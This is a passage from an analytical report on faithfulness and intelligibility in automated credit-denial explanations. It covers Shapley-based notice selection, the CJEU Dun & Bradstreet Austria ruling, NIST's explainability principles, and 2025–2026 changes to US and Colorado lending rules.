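The averages are a form of Shapley value called B-Shap, and they add up to the difference in risk between the applicant and the reference.

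The procedure produces notices, but it also contains an implicit test of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, it always picks the notice *N* with the highest score on this measure:

Faith(*N*) = Corr[*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *D* replaced), share of *N*'s factors that are in *D*]

Here *s* is the risk score, *x* is the application, and *D* is a group of factors that take the reference's values instead of the applicant's. The correlation covers all such groups and gives the most weight to very small and very large ones. A notice scores well if the risk score tends to fall further when *D* includes more of the factors the notice names.

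They argue that the test's reference should be close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, and applicants who want to qualify next time need to know what separates them from someone who barely qualified. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this choice, but their illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input, which describes an unusually strong applicant.

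The argument from the notice's purpose is convincing, but the regulation gives it less support, because only one of the two accepted methods uses applicants near the pass mark. The other lets a lender use the average of all applicants, including those it refused.

How to treat combined effects remains an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

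| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect in half, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. A rule based on single corrections would name credit history and utilisation. Suppose the applicant's score must fall by 3.5 for approval, and the utilisation figure is wrong. Correcting it would get the applicant the loan, but the B-Shap notice gives them no reason to check it.

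The other rule has its own flaw. If a model penalizes applicants who have either of two problems, fixing one doesn't remove the penalty for an applicant who has both. The rule then gives neither problem any weight, although together they may have decided the case. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting doesn't settle which rule to use. They also leave open how to assess each comparison in the test and how to combine the results.

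I would add that all of this assumes a fixed list of factors.

A language model that reads a whole application, including free text, has no such list. The bank could not rely only on the model's own account of its reasons. It would have to define the factors and then find out which ones affect the decision, for example by rewriting applications as Matton and colleagues rewrote questions.

### The EU right to an explanation

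The main European judgment on this subject arose after a phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment. The agency argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

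The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must therefore be faithful to the profiling that took place. If that profiling differed from what the credit agency had told CK, the claimant, the agency had to explain how the actual profiling reached its result.

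The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, even if it was accurate. Importance scores for all 900 tokens of a loan application would presumably fail too. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court required explanations to be both faithful and intelligible because people need to understand the real reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

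The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The honest loan letter about the postcode gives this kind of information, but it is an incomplete account of the "procedure and principles" because it leaves out why the address mattered.

CK may not be able to check what she receives. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed what she would need to do so, including the formula, her value on each factor and other scores calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This could work well, because an authority, unlike a single customer, can compare an explanation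 with the system. However, the judgment doesn't require anyone to run a perturbation test.

### NIST's separate principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no power to impose such duties, but it separates the properties more clearly than either law. For NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles:

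- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in conditions that suit its design, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The false letter about income could satisfy the first two principles, which Phillips and colleagues say don't require an explanation to be correct. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A bank could be right to refuse a loan and still give the wrong reason.

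The two middle principles can conflict. A tornado warning that tells people to take action is easy to understand but doesn't explain why forecasters issued it. An engineer fixing a system may need a long technical account that would be useless to most people. Phillips and colleagues therefore want measures of accuracy to allow for different levels of detail.

The tests are reviewed separately for each principle, but some depend on more than one. Simulatability is listed under meaningfulness, although it also depends on the explanation's accuracy.

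They also conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. This matters for adverse action notices because the duty also applies to human loan officers. The reasons they give must relate to factors they actually reviewed in the applicant's record. An officer can meet that standard without knowing which factor was decisive.

### Reasons an expert would reject

None of these texts requires reasons that an expert would accept. The official interpretation of Regulation B comes close to ruling out such a requirement. If "age of automobile" was an actual reason for a refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

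This makes sense given the purpose of the notices. If lenders could give only respectable reasons, they could send the false letter about income but not the accurate one about the postcode. Other rules govern the decision itself, including whether a lender may use a factor at all. Alignment is still useful to the bank, which can compare a model's real reasons with the bank's lending policy to see whether the model needs fixing.

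The laws also do not specify how to measure the properties they require. Neither sets a minimum score for faithfulness or requires a company to test whether applicants understand what it sends them.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), also called for more specific reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) pointed out that the circular's examples were much more specific than the broad reasons on the agency's own form, such as "unable to verify income". The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025. The duty remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation, but lenders have less guidance on how to meet it.

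A larger change took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the agency received opposed the change. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on disparate treatment.

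The bank would therefore still have to name the postcode in its notice. A faithful notice could still show an applicant that the model penalised minority neighbourhoods, but the applicant could no longer use the effects test in Regulation B to challenge the practice.

The advocacy group Better Markets has criticized the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It said that the OCC ignores, in its AI framework, the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, November 2026).

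Colorado's amended AI law will require banks, from January 1, 2027, to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend to those two activities.

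Access to the data would help the applicant whose utilisation figure was wrong, because they could find the mistake even if the notice didn't mention it. It would help less with the refused loan, because a list containing both the income and the postcode doesn't show which one caused the refusal.
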